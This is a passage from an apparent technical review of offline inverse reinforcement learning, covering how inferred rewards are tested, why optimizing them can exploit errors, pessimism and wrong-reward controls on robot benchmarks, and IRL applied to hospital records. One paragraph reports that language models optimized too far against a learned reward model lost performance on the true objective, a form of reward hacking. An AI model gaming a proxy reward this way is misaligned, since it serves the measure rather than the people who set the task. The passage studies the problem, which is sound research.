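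For robots with nearly deterministic dynamics, resemblance to expert transitions can still be a useful training signal. OffSim+, an extension for mixed logs, also requires expert transitions to earn a higher average reward than auxiliary ones by a chosen margin. Using 20,000 transitions and seven seeds, Ahn and colleagues found that their methods had the highest return in 13 of 15 tests, and ML-IRL had the highest in the other two. With expert and medium data on Half-Cheetah, OffSim+ scored 11,620, ML-IRL 9,468 and cloning 2,426. The policy step also included a cloning term, so these results can't be attributed to the reward alone.

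One of ML-IRL's wins shows why return is a poor measure of recovery. Ahn and colleagues treated the medium policy as the expert and gave the methods medium and random data. ML-IRL scored 7,677 on Half-Cheetah, while the demonstrator's return was 5,035. ML-IRL may have learned a useful reward for running, but its policy runs so much faster than the demonstrator that it does not faithfully copy the behaviour the reward was meant to explain.

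OffSim has no uncertainty penalty and deliberately makes its model more random. With the reward held fixed, this model gave returns 3% to 13% higher than a low-variance model on all five Half-Cheetah logs. High returns on these robots therefore don't require a penalty on predicted variance, at least when a cloning term keeps the policy close to the logged behavior.

Researchers working with known rewards are also reconsidering the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that penalties often harm performance when the uncertainty estimates are inaccurate. It treats the dynamics model as a random variable and includes uncertainty about the model in the policy's objective.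 Inaccurate estimates are a greater concern for ML-IRL, because a reward that compensates for the penalty will contain the same errors, which will affect any later use of that reward.

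## Tests that optimize a new policy against the inferred reward

A reward can fit every choice in the log and still produce a poor policy when optimized. The optimizer compares options that the expert never took and picks the one with the highest score. When many scores contain errors, the highest often has a large error. *RENEW* (2026) describes the same problem in dynamics models, where a policy that plans in a model fitted to a fixed log will exploit the model's unreliable transitions.

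### A hundred untried actions

Suppose the demonstrated action has a true reward of 2 and an inferred reward of 2. The log contains none of the 100 other actions, which all have a true reward of 0. Their inferred rewards have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. Any one of them has only a 2.3% chance of looking better than the demonstrated action, but the chance that at least one does is

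$$1-\Phi(2)^{100}\approx0.90,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. On average, choosing the highest score raises the inferred reward from 2 to about 2.5 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 0.2.

With a penalty of 1 on unseen actions, an error has to exceed 3 to cause a mistake, and the chance of a mistake falls to $1-\Phi(3)^{100}\approx0.13$. The right penalty depends on the number of unseen actions. With 10,000 of them, a penalty of 1 would almost always fail, and keeping the risk at 13% would take a penalty of about 2.2. The penalty can also make the optimizer reject a better action. If the only alternative were an unseen action with a true reward of 2.5, the optimizer would choose it 69% of the time without the penalty and 31% of the time with a penalty of 1.

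Correlated errors make failure less frequent because they leave fewer independent chances for a large error. Without a penalty, the optimizer picks an unseen action 38% of the time if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and 2.3% of the time if all 100 actions share one error. But when a shared error is large, many bad actions look good at once, so ruling out the highest-scoring one does not help.

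Long horizons make failure more likely because each decision is another chance for a mistake. If a policy faces 100 new unseen actions at each of ten decisions, it makes at least one mistake 74% of the time even with the penalty of 1. Small reward errors can also add up. Suppose finishing a task gives a one-time reward of 10, and the inferred reward for staying in some unseen state is too high by 0.2 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, staying there forever appears to be worth 20, so the policy never finishes the task.

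### Errors in the reward and in the dynamics model

A policy trained offline also depends on estimated dynamics. Let $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ be the inferred reward and the learned dynamics model. The amount by which planning overstates a policy's true return is

$$J_{\hat P}(\pi;\hat r)-J_P(\pi;r)=\frac{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\hat r-r]}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,V^\pi_{\hat r}(s')\Big].$$

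The first term on the right side is the reward error in the states the policy actually visits. The second is the dynamics error, weighted by the value of each next state under the inferred reward. A mistaken reward can therefore make a dynamics error much more harmful.

For example, suppose the doctor's usual treatment is worth 2. The model predicts that an untried treatment has a 50% chance of leading to a condition absent from the log, where the inferred reward is 6 and the true reward is 0. In reality, the treatment never leads to that condition and is worth 0. Planning with the model gives the untried treatment a value of 3, so the policy chooses it. Correcting either the reward or the model would have prevented the mistake, but the equation counts the whole error as dynamics error because no real patient reaches the condition where the reward is wrong.

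If the analyst instead trained a policy on this reward in the real environment, the policy would try the treatment, gain nothing and return to the doctor's choice, so the reward would pass that test even though it fails offline. A reward can also pass offline and fail in the real environment. If the model wrongly treats a condition as unreachable, IRL inside the model has no rollouts there to lower the condition's reward, and a policy trained in the real environment may reach it.

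### Retraining in the original environment

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE's learned reward by replacing the simulator's true reward with it and training a policy online in the simulator with soft actor-critic. They report that the learned reward guided training well and that training was more stable than with the true reward. They attribute this to the learned reward's conservatism.

This design removes dynamics error from the policy step. It also tests the reward rigorously, because trying actions corrects the learner's mistaken beliefs about their consequences but leaves errors in the inferred reward in place. If the learner reaches a state whose inferred reward is too high, it will keep collecting that reward. However, the design tests the reward only under the dynamics that produced the demonstrations.

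*BiCQL-ML* and *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* used the same design. The latter's method, LFIRL, first trains a diffusion policy, a generative model that turns random noise into an expert-like action. If the expert is soft-optimal, the model gives how the Q-value changes with the action, which determines $Q$ up to an unknown offset in each state. These offsets amount to potential shaping. LFIRL sets them to keep the implied rewards small and give zero value to states where episodes end.

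Policies retrained on LFIRL's reward had the best or nearly the best final scores in most of the maze and robot-kitchen tests. Removing the offset consistently worsened the results. In theory, shaping should not change the best policy in the original environment if it leaves the value of ended episodes at zero. The drop may therefore come from errors at the ends of episodes, or from a reward that was harder for the learner to optimize.

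The LFIRL experiments also compared inferred and true rewards on the same states and actions across six tasks. The average correlation was 0.77 for LFIRL, 0.64 for ValueDICE, 0.54 for CLARE and 0.47 for Offline ML-IRL. These correlations are little evidence that a reward is safe to optimize. In the hundred-action example, a sample drawn half from the demonstrated action and half from the unseen ones would have a correlation of 0.82, even though the optimizer fails 90% of the time. A low correlation doesn't prove failure either, because harmless reward shaping can reduce it.

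On Push-T, where a robot pushes a block into position, Offline ML-IRL's reward had a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward. But when used to separate good trajectories from bad ones in a balanced set, it was right only 43% of the time, worse than guessing. An optimizer compares whole trajectories, so the problem is more serious than the correlation suggests.

None of these retraining tests tracks the inferred and true returns together as optimization proceeds. The clearest evidence that a learned reward can rise while the true reward falls comes from language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes 2023 work by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing a learned reward too far eventually harmed performance on the true objective. They measured optimization by how far the model had moved from its starting point. A reward model can, for example,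 pick up users' preference for long answers. However, such reward models usually learn from people's comparisons of answers, so the size of the effect may differ for rewards inferred from demonstrations.

Dong and colleagues tested the closest case in imitation learning from logged demonstrations, the Min-Dist rule. It worked well offline but failed on every online task.

### Labelling another log

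Zeng and colleagues tested whether Offline ML-IRL's reward would work with a different dataset. They inferred the reward from expert demonstrations and the medium-expert log, used it to label every transition in the medium-replay log, and ran MOPO on the labelled log. They report performance similar to running Offline ML-IRL directly on medium-replay data, which had scored 9,383 on Half-Cheetah, 4,093 on Walker2d and 2,890 on Hopper with 10,000 expert transitions.

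While Offline ML-IRL infers the reward, its uncertainty penalty helps keep the policy away from poorly covered behaviour, so the reward need not be low there. The new medium-replay log contains plenty of clumsy behaviour from early in training, so a model newly fitted to it should be more certain about such behaviour, and the penalty should be smaller. If the reward had depended heavily on the old penalty, performance should have dropped. The similar scores suggest that this dependence was not a serious problem on these robots.

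However, MOPO still applied its penalty when training on the new log, so the policy had little freedom to exploit the reward outside the data. The robots and their dynamics were also unchanged. The result supports reusing the reward with another log and a conservative learner, but it doesn't show that the reward is safe to optimize without the penalty.

In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) directly compared learned rewards with true rewards, although they labelled the same log they had used to learn the reward. Their method rewards states and actions that lead to features the expert visits often. To limit overestimation, it adds a little noise to expert states and actions and trains the reward to fall as the noisy versions get further from the originals. They tested the labels with two offline learners, f-DVL and SparseQL. The table averages their results by group of tasks.

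| Tasks | Cloning | f-DVL, true reward | f-DVL, SR-Reward | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four walking and running robots | 92.8 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 93.1 |
| Four robot-hand tasks | 97.3 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 84.8 | 104.3 |
| Three object-manipulation tasks | 54.5 | – | 65.0 | – | 73.1 |

On the walking and running robots, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly worse than those trained on the true reward and about as well as cloning. On the manipulation tasks, where the data had no true rewards, they did clearly better than cloning. With SparseQL on the robot-hand tasks, they scored almost 20 points higher than policies trained on the true reward. A learned reward can lead to a higher true return than the true reward does if it is easier to learn from or keeps the policy close to good demonstrations.

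*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) also emphasizes ease of learning. Its method learns a reward from human preferences and uses it to label the original log. On D4RL, it matched the performance obtained with the true reward.

The SR-Reward scores could hide cases where the inferred reward rose while the true return fell, because Azad and colleagues measured the true return every 10,000 training steps and kept the best version of each policy. If a policy improved at first and then began to exploit the reward, they would have kept the version from before the decline.

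### Retraining under changed dynamics

Changing the dynamics tests whether an inferred reward transfers better than a policy. Villin and colleagues computed the best policy for each inferred reward using the exact dynamics of each new environment, so any loss in performance came from the reward. As described earlier, a reward inferred from one environment did worse than a behaviour clone when the training environments varied unevenly.

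The same happened when they varied evenly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.182 for the reward inferred from a single environment and 0.151 for the clone. With demonstrations spread over ten environments, the two-phase method's reward had a worst loss of 0.029.

In a hospital, the analyst would also have to estimate the new dynamics. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a sepsis simulator with 128 patient conditions and 8 treatment combinations. They had a log of an expert's decisions under the original dynamics and a log of other decisions from a version with altered clinical transitions. The discount factor and entropy weight also differed between the two versions.

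A two-step method infers the reward from the expert's log and then uses it to plan with the new log. Hao and colleagues compare it with a coupled method that solves the Bellman equations for both environments together. They prove that coupling removes the leading effect of an imperfect fit to the original environment's Bellman equation, though errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain. A variant called coupled-offset starts from the two-step answer and learns a correction.

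The table shows results for 2,500 expert episodes, 25,000 episodes from the new environment and the lowest entropy weight tested. Errors are mean squared errors, and regret is the return lost compared with the best policy.

| Measure | Two-step | Coupled | Coupled-offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error on the expert's log | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |
| Q-value error on the new log | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
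| Q-value error on the new policy's chosen actions | 82.74 | 6.72 | 6.38 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The two-step method's error was 15 times larger on the actions its policy chose than on the logged ones. Exploitation would produce such a gap, but poor estimates in rare conditions could also explain part of it, because the figure for chosen actions weights every condition equally.

Regret barely changed despite the large difference in Q-value error. An error that raises the value of every treatment in a condition by the same amount does not affect the choice between them, and errors in rare conditions have little effect on the average return. Coupled-offset had more than three times the reward error of the two-step method but slightly lower regret. Hao and colleagues trace its reward error mainly to the no-treatment baseline, which shifts the inferred rewards of all the other treatments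 together. A test of a reward has to evaluate the resulting policy, because errors in rewards or values can be a poor guide to regret.

The experiment isolates estimation error by fixing the reward of no treatment in advance. It does not test what happens when that assumption is wrong, as in the earlier example of hospitals with different recovery rates.

### Pessimism, sets of rewards and closeness to the expert

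Pessimism protects a new policy only if it still applies when someone optimizes the reward. Offline ML-IRL keeps its penalty separate from the reward, so an analyst who passes on only the reward removes the protection. CLARE and SR-Reward build pessimism into the reward, but only near the data. Azad and colleagues warn that SR-Reward can still overrate states far from the demonstrations, which makes it better suited to offline learners than to those that explore. If the dynamics change, the analyst also needs a new penalty, because treatments in the data may then have different effects. A strong penalty can also make a bad reward appear to work.

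Another remedy is to optimize against several plausible rewards and score each action by its lowest estimate. In the hundred-action example, using the lower of two independent estimates cuts the failure rate from 90% to about 5%, because both estimates must overrate the same unseen action to cause a failure. But two networks trained on the same log may make the same mistakes, and if their errors are identical, the rate stays at 90%.

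The guaranteed set from PIRLO, the algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues, offers a different kind of protection. With high probability, every reward in it makes the expert's policy optimal under the true dynamics, so no untried action can appear to beat the expert in the original environment. But that also limits what the set can recommend. Suppose the analyst looks for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the expert,

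$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J(\pi;r)-J(\pi^E;r)\big],$$

where $\mathcal R$ contains only feasible rewards. The gain can never be positive, and copying the expert gives zero. A set becomes more useful when the dynamics change, because its members may then disagree about what to do and show the analyst where the log is uninformative.

An analyst can also keep the new policy close to a clone $\pi_{\rm BC}$. For a single decision, maximizing the inferred reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clone gives

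$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_{\rm BC}(a)\,\exp\big(\hat r(a)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the clone gives the demonstrated action 99% probability and each of the 100 unseen actions 0.01%. With $\beta=1$, the new policy typically chooses the demonstrated action about 99.8% of the time, so the errors do almost no harm. But if one unseen action really were worth 4, and the inferred reward were correct about this, the policy would still choose it less than 0.1% of the time.

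Staying close to the expert's old actions is a poor safeguard when they no longer suit the environment. In the evenly varied environments that Villin and colleagues tested, the clone's worst loss was about five times that of the policy optimized for the reward inferred from ten environments. RIME, which trains one policy to imitate experts across several environments, did much better than the clone there, with a worst loss of 0.049. With unevenly varied training environments, RIME's worst loss was 0.245, higher than the clone's 0.200.

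## Control experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

A conservative learner can do well with a bad reward if its pessimism keeps it close to good behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training offline algorithms on deliberately wrong rewards. They kept the states and actions in each dataset but replaced the reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Offline learners often did well even with the reversed reward, although a learner that could explore freely would do very badly with it.

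### Results on robots

The study covered about 16,000 agents trained with five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, CQL, IQL and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic and train a policy against a deliberately low estimate of its value. The decision transformer predicts actions from a target return. The table shows ATAC's average scores over ten seeds on some of the 15 D4RL datasets, on the usual scale where an expert scores about 100.

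| Log | Data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
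| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium Hopper dataset, the policies trained with the three wrong rewards all outperformed the one trained with the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for nearly all of the 1,000 possible steps, although none of the wrong rewards was designed to encourage this. The robot stayed upright for 808 steps under the true reward and 457 in the data.

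The effect was weaker on the medium-replay logs, which mix data from many policies, and it disappeared on Half-Cheetah unless the data came from an expert. On Half-Cheetah's medium-expert log, training on the true reward doubled the score, and policies trained on wrong rewards did worse than behavior cloning.

For each log and each reward, Li and colleagues chose the level of pessimism that gave the highest true return. The scores therefore show how well training with a wrong reward can work when the true return is available for tuning.

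Transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls were removed, but only when training on wrong rewards. In a separate run with the true reward and the same transitions removed, ATAC scored 88.1 on medium Hopper data, so the removal doesn't explain the high scores there. On Hopper data from a random policy, however, the removal raised the true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, near the bottom of the 18.4 to 30.5 range that ATAC got with wrong rewards.

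Removing the transitions where the walker falls, rather than changing the reward, probably caused CQL's low score with zero reward on medium Walker2d data. CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed.

On 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards usually matched or outperformed behavior cloning. In peg insertion, ATAC succeeded between 83% and 92% of the time with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for cloning, but in drawer opening it succeeded only 35% of the time with zero reward, compared with 88% for cloning. The researchers had added a signal to these logs that marked success as the end of an episode. They note that this robustness to wrong rewards would generally not appear in the original benchmark, where successes and failures last equally long.

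### Why the reward can matter so little

Pessimism favours policies that stay where there is data, whatever the reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the labelled returns of any two policies from the same state differ by at most 20. If the penalty for each step outside the data exceeds 20, a policy that could have stayed within the data never benefits from leaving.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

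$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the log, right or wrong, and $c_\mu(s,a)$ is 1 if the data never contain that state and action and 0 otherwise. They call this tendency to stay in the data a survival instinct. It looks further ahead than cloning does, because an action that is common in the log may lead to a state where the log stops.

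In a grid-world example, an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical episodes that end when the agent touches the lava. A behavior-cloning policy copies the majority, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. A pessimistic planner called PEVI gets 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

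PEVI works backwards from the last step. It subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action that the log contains $n$ times at that step, and it gives a very low value to any state where the log contains no action. With $\beta=1$ and zero reward, if the failed episodes touch the lava on the fifth step, the state they end in gets a value of −16. The penalty lowers the value of the successful route by at most 0.1 per step, or 2 in total, so PEVI takes that route. Reversing the reward shifts these values by only about 1.

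The planner doesn't need the reward because episode length already indicates which episodes in the log went well, since someone stopped the bad ones early. Hopper's logs have the same property, since an episode ends when the robot falls and longer episodes have higher returns. All Half-Cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how well they went.

In a hospital, the direction of this effect would depend on why records end, since patients leave the log both when they die and when they are well enough to go home. If the analyst treats discharge as missing data, a pessimistic learner could favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. If the analyst records death as a permanent state within the data, a policy can stay in the data by letting patients die. Li and colleagues removed the robots' falls for the same reason.

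### The formal conditions

The theorem requires the log to cover everything the best policy does. It also requires positive data bias, which means that every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem is good under the true reward. Call a policy $\delta$-optimal if its labelled return is within $\delta$ of the constrained optimum and its discounted number of steps outside the data is at most $\delta$. The bias condition is that, for every wrong reward under consideration, such a policy loses at most $\epsilon+O(\delta)$ of true return. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

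$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon+O\big(\delta+\kappa(\delta)\big)$$

with high probability, apart from an error that vanishes as the log grows. Here $\kappa(\delta)$ is the most labelled return that a policy can gain by leaving the data slightly.

This holds only if the algorithm is very pessimistic. It must do well under every reward that agrees with the labels on the data, including those that fall as low as $-(K/\delta+2)$ elsewhere, where $K$ is an upper bound on $\kappa$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, this could be as low as −202. The proof also does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays in the data.

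Several kinds of log meet the bias condition. If an optimal expert produced all the data, staying in the data means acting optimally, so $\epsilon=0$ for any reward. Supervision can have a similar effect. If a senior doctor blocks any treatment that would lower a patient's expected return by more than 0.05 compared with the best option, then with $\gamma=0.9$ every policy that stays in the log is within 0.5 of optimal. Potential shaping is harmless too, because it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

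The guarantee that any reward will do may not hold for data from an imperfect expert. If the expert occasionally takes a very bad action, a policy can repeat it constantly without leaving the data. The soft-optimal expert in most IRL models gives every action some probability, so it sometimes takes such actions. A count-based penalty still discourages rare actions, but it does not restore the guarantee.

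### Which D4RL tasks can test a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found that many D4RL tasks barely depend on the reward. They compared policies trained on the true reward with policies trained on zero reward and on a constant equal to the average reward in the dataset. Their table uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies logged actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. With zero reward, all the weights are equal, so AWR becomes behaviour cloning.

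They scored each task by the share of performance that depends on the reward,

$$\frac{\max(J_{\rm true}-J_{\rm best},\,0)}{J_{\rm true}-J_{\rm worst}},$$

where $J_{\rm best}$ and $J_{\rm worst}$ are the highest and lowest returns among zero reward, average reward and a random policy.

| Log | True reward | Average | Zero | Random policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
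| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | −285.8 | 11.4% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20% and kept five of the 17 tasks: the three at the top of the table, Half-Cheetah with random data, and one robot-kitchen task. The maze tasks require a reward because the agent in the data travels to many places, and nothing in the data identifies which one is the goal.

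Their own method learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectory snippets, and they tested five ways of choosing the pairs. Scores are scaled so that training on the true reward gives 100 and a random policy gives 0. On medium Half-Cheetah data, all five scored between 94 and 103, but a reward of zero everywhere would score about 95, so this task can't distinguish good rewards from useless ones. In the medium maze, by contrast, the five scored between 44 and 86, and zero reward would score below 0.

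Whether a dataset is suitable for testing rewards also depends on the learner. With the true reward, AWR scored only 670 on Half-Cheetah's medium-expert dataset, although half of that data comes from an expert-level policy. A learner that does so poorly with the true reward can't be used to measure how much a good reward helps. On the same task, ATAC did twice as well with the true reward as with a wrong one.

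### What this means for offline IRL

These experiments did not use rewards inferred by IRL, but they suggest that a high return from a conservative pipeline does not show that the pipeline recovered the reward unless it does worse with an uninformative one. Outperforming behaviour cloning is not enough, because ATAC trained with zero reward beat it by about 40 points on medium Hopper data. An IRL method could therefore achieve that gain even if its reward contributed nothing.

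A simple way to report the control is the fraction

$$\frac{J_{\rm inferred}-J_{\rm uninformative}}{J_{\rm true}-J_{\rm uninformative}}.$$

Suppose a policy trained with the true reward scores 90 and one trained with the inferred reward scores 85. If training with zero reward gives 45, the inferred reward supplied 89% of the possible benefit (40 of 45 points). If it gives 80, the inferred reward supplied half (5 of 10 points). When the true reward and zero reward give nearly the same score, the task can't test the inferred reward. The comparison is fair only if every reward gets the same data, learner and tuning. It should also include more than one uninformative reward, because a constant can carry information. As Shin and colleagues point out, a positive constant makes AWR favour longer episodes.

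It is unclear whether any offline IRL paper has run the full control, which would compare a method with its own pipeline trained on an uninformative reward. The main D4RL comparisons for CLARE and Offline ML-IRL are with other algorithms. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) comes close. It labels nine robot logs by their resemblance to one demonstration and trains IQL on the labels. Its UDS baseline keeps the true reward on the demonstration and gives every other transition the lowest possible reward, so it cannot rank the unlabelled episodes. The total scores were 685.5 for optimal transport, 494.9 for UDS and 692.4 for the true reward.

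Most of that gain is good evidence that the labels were useful, but the gain varies by dataset. On Half-Cheetah's medium-expert data, optimal transport scored 89.6 and UDS scored 63.0. On the medium data, optimal transport scored 43.3, UDS scored 42.4, and behavior cloning scored 42.6.

Zeng and colleagues transferred their inferred reward to medium-replay logs and got returns similar to Offline ML-IRL's own, which were 76% to 82% of the expert's. For a rough comparison, the best wrong-reward scores that Li and colleagues found on those logs, with any algorithm, were 40 for Half-Cheetah, 70 for Walker2d and 77 for Hopper. This suggests that the inferred reward helped on Half-Cheetah, but provides little evidence for the other two. Because the learners differed, only a wrong-reward control with MOPO itself could establish whether the inferred reward helped.

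Research on rewards learned from preferences has adopted such controls. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) screens its datasets with the same three wrong rewards, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports true-reward and zero-reward scores for every task.

Changing only the reward model can also show that rewards matter. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) used four reward models to label the same 150 demonstrations on a real robot arm, then trained IQL on each set of labels. Success rates over 30 trials ranged from 16.7% to 83.3%.

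An inferred reward that passes this control contains useful information about the task, but it could still be a shaped version of the expert's reward, or wrong in states the learner never visited. Failing the control does not prove that a reward is bad, since even the true reward fails on some logs.

### Protection from a bad reward

This insensitivity is an advantage for someone who only wants a good policy. If a log contains only safe states and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely leave them, even if IRL inferred a badly wrong reward.

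Li and colleagues tested the safety claim on 16 simulated navigation logs. They deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost and ran ATAC on the rest with the true reward and no explicit safety constraint. ATAC met the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialized safe-learning method for each task met it on seven. But on two tasks where a car drives in circles, ATAC's cost was more than five times the limit, so removing unsafe records does not guarantee safety in practice.

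*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) found similar robustness in a medical setting, where patients label the data to express their preferences. The researchers reversed a growing share of the labels, and performance dropped significantly only when all of them were wrong. They suggest that pessimism may explain this robustness.

The protection against wrong rewards lasts only while the policy stays within good data. Half-Cheetah's medium-expert dataset includes mediocre running, and policies trained with the wrong rewards ran that way while staying within the data.

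Pessimism can also stop a correct reward from improving the policy. Li and colleagues warn that offline learners can reproduce social biases in the data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not correct them. If doctors consistently undertreated pain in one group of patients, and the data contain no better treatment for that group, a pessimistic policy will keep undertreating them even if it is rewarded for their comfort.

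## Studies of clinicians' objectives in hospital records

Researchers who apply IRL to hospital records have no true reward or simulator to test against, so they mostly check how often the fitted policy picks the clinician's treatment and whether the inferred reward makes medical sense. Most of these studies use MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital.

### Turning a patient record into an MDP

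A raw record lists measurements and doses at irregular times. A monitor may log heart rate several times an hour, while a laboratory measures blood acidity every few hours. To build an MDP, the analyst divides the record into equal time steps and fills the gaps. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used 10-minute steps and fitted a curve to each patient's measurements. Lee and colleagues used four-hour steps for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and took the mean or sum of the readings in each step.

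Long time steps can obscure whether a patient's condition prompted a treatment or resulted from it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 for an hour, the doctor starts a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), and the pressure is 75 for the next three hours. The four-hour mean is 70. If the state and the treatment are both taken from this four-hour step, the doctor appears to have given the drug to a patient whose pressure was already acceptable. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) studies the choice of step length.

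The measurements in each step become the state. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) fills gaps with the last measured value, or with a normal value if there is no earlier measurement, so an untested patient looks healthy. It then groups patients into 200 clusters because its algorithm needs a finite list of states. *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (Asoh, Shiro and colleagues, 2013) uses only three states.

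These studies define actions by grouping doses into levels. Lee and colleagues used one level for no vasopressor and four for the quartiles of dose. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) combined five vasopressor levels with five levels of intravenous fluid. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) used four levels of each.

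| Study | Condition | Cohort | Time step | State | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asoh and colleagues | Diabetes | 801 visit sequences | About 30 days | 3 levels of one blood test | 38 |
| Yu and colleagues | Ventilation and sedation | 707 admissions | 10 minutes | 13 features | 8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Sepsis | 17,898 patients | 4 hours | 46 features | 5 |
| Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez | Low blood pressure | 16,502 patients | 30 minutes | 18 measurements, plus background data | 25 |
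| Chang and colleagues | Low blood pressure | 9,404 stays | 2 hours | 29 measurements, plus background data | 16 |

The analyst also chooses which patients to include and what the reward may depend on. Yu and colleagues excluded patients who were not successfully discharged. Their data therefore contain no hospital deaths, and the inferred reward cannot show how clinicians weighed the risk of death.

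### Diabetes: from visits to a statement about goals

In a small study, Asoh and colleagues used only the diabetes data from the records of heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital.

1. Each visit became one step. The researchers cut a patient's sequence wherever two visits were more than 75 days apart and kept sequences longer than 24 visits. This left 32,198 visits.
2. The state was the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Values below 6 counted as normal, values from 6 to 8 as medium and higher values as severe.
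3. The action was the combination of drug types that the doctor prescribed.
4. They estimated transition probabilities by counting, after adding 1 to every count so that no probability was zero.
5. The reward depended only on the state. Its three values were non-negative and summed to 1.
6. A sampling algorithm searched for rewards that made the records likely, starting from the assumption that all rewards were equally plausible.

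The search settled almost entirely on 0.01 for normal, 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for severe. Taken literally, these values would mean that the doctors wanted their patients' blood sugar to stay moderately high.

Asoh and colleagues found this counter-intuitive. They suggested that many patients were already in the medium range when they arrived, so keeping them there may have been the best doctors could aim for. They also suspected the model was too simple.

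The likelihood formula they give offers another explanation. It is

$$\Pr(s_i,a_i\mid r)=\frac{\exp Q^*(s_i,a_i)}{\sum_{s,a}\exp Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*$ is the optimal Q-function for reward $r$. The soft-optimal model divides by a sum over the treatments available in the patient's current state. This formula divides by a sum over all states as well, so a reward scores well if it gives high value to the states where patients usually are, whatever the doctors prescribed.

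To estimate roughly how strong this effect is, suppose that all 38 treatments have the same Q-value within each state, so the doctors' choices carry no information, and that Q-values are 1 higher in the rewarded state than elsewhere.

| State given nearly all the reward | Share of visits | Reported log-likelihood | Log-likelihood if treatments are equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17.8% | −159,878 | −161,300 |
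| Medium | 65.0% | −143,568 | −146,100 |
| Severe | 17.2% | −162,928 | −161,500 |

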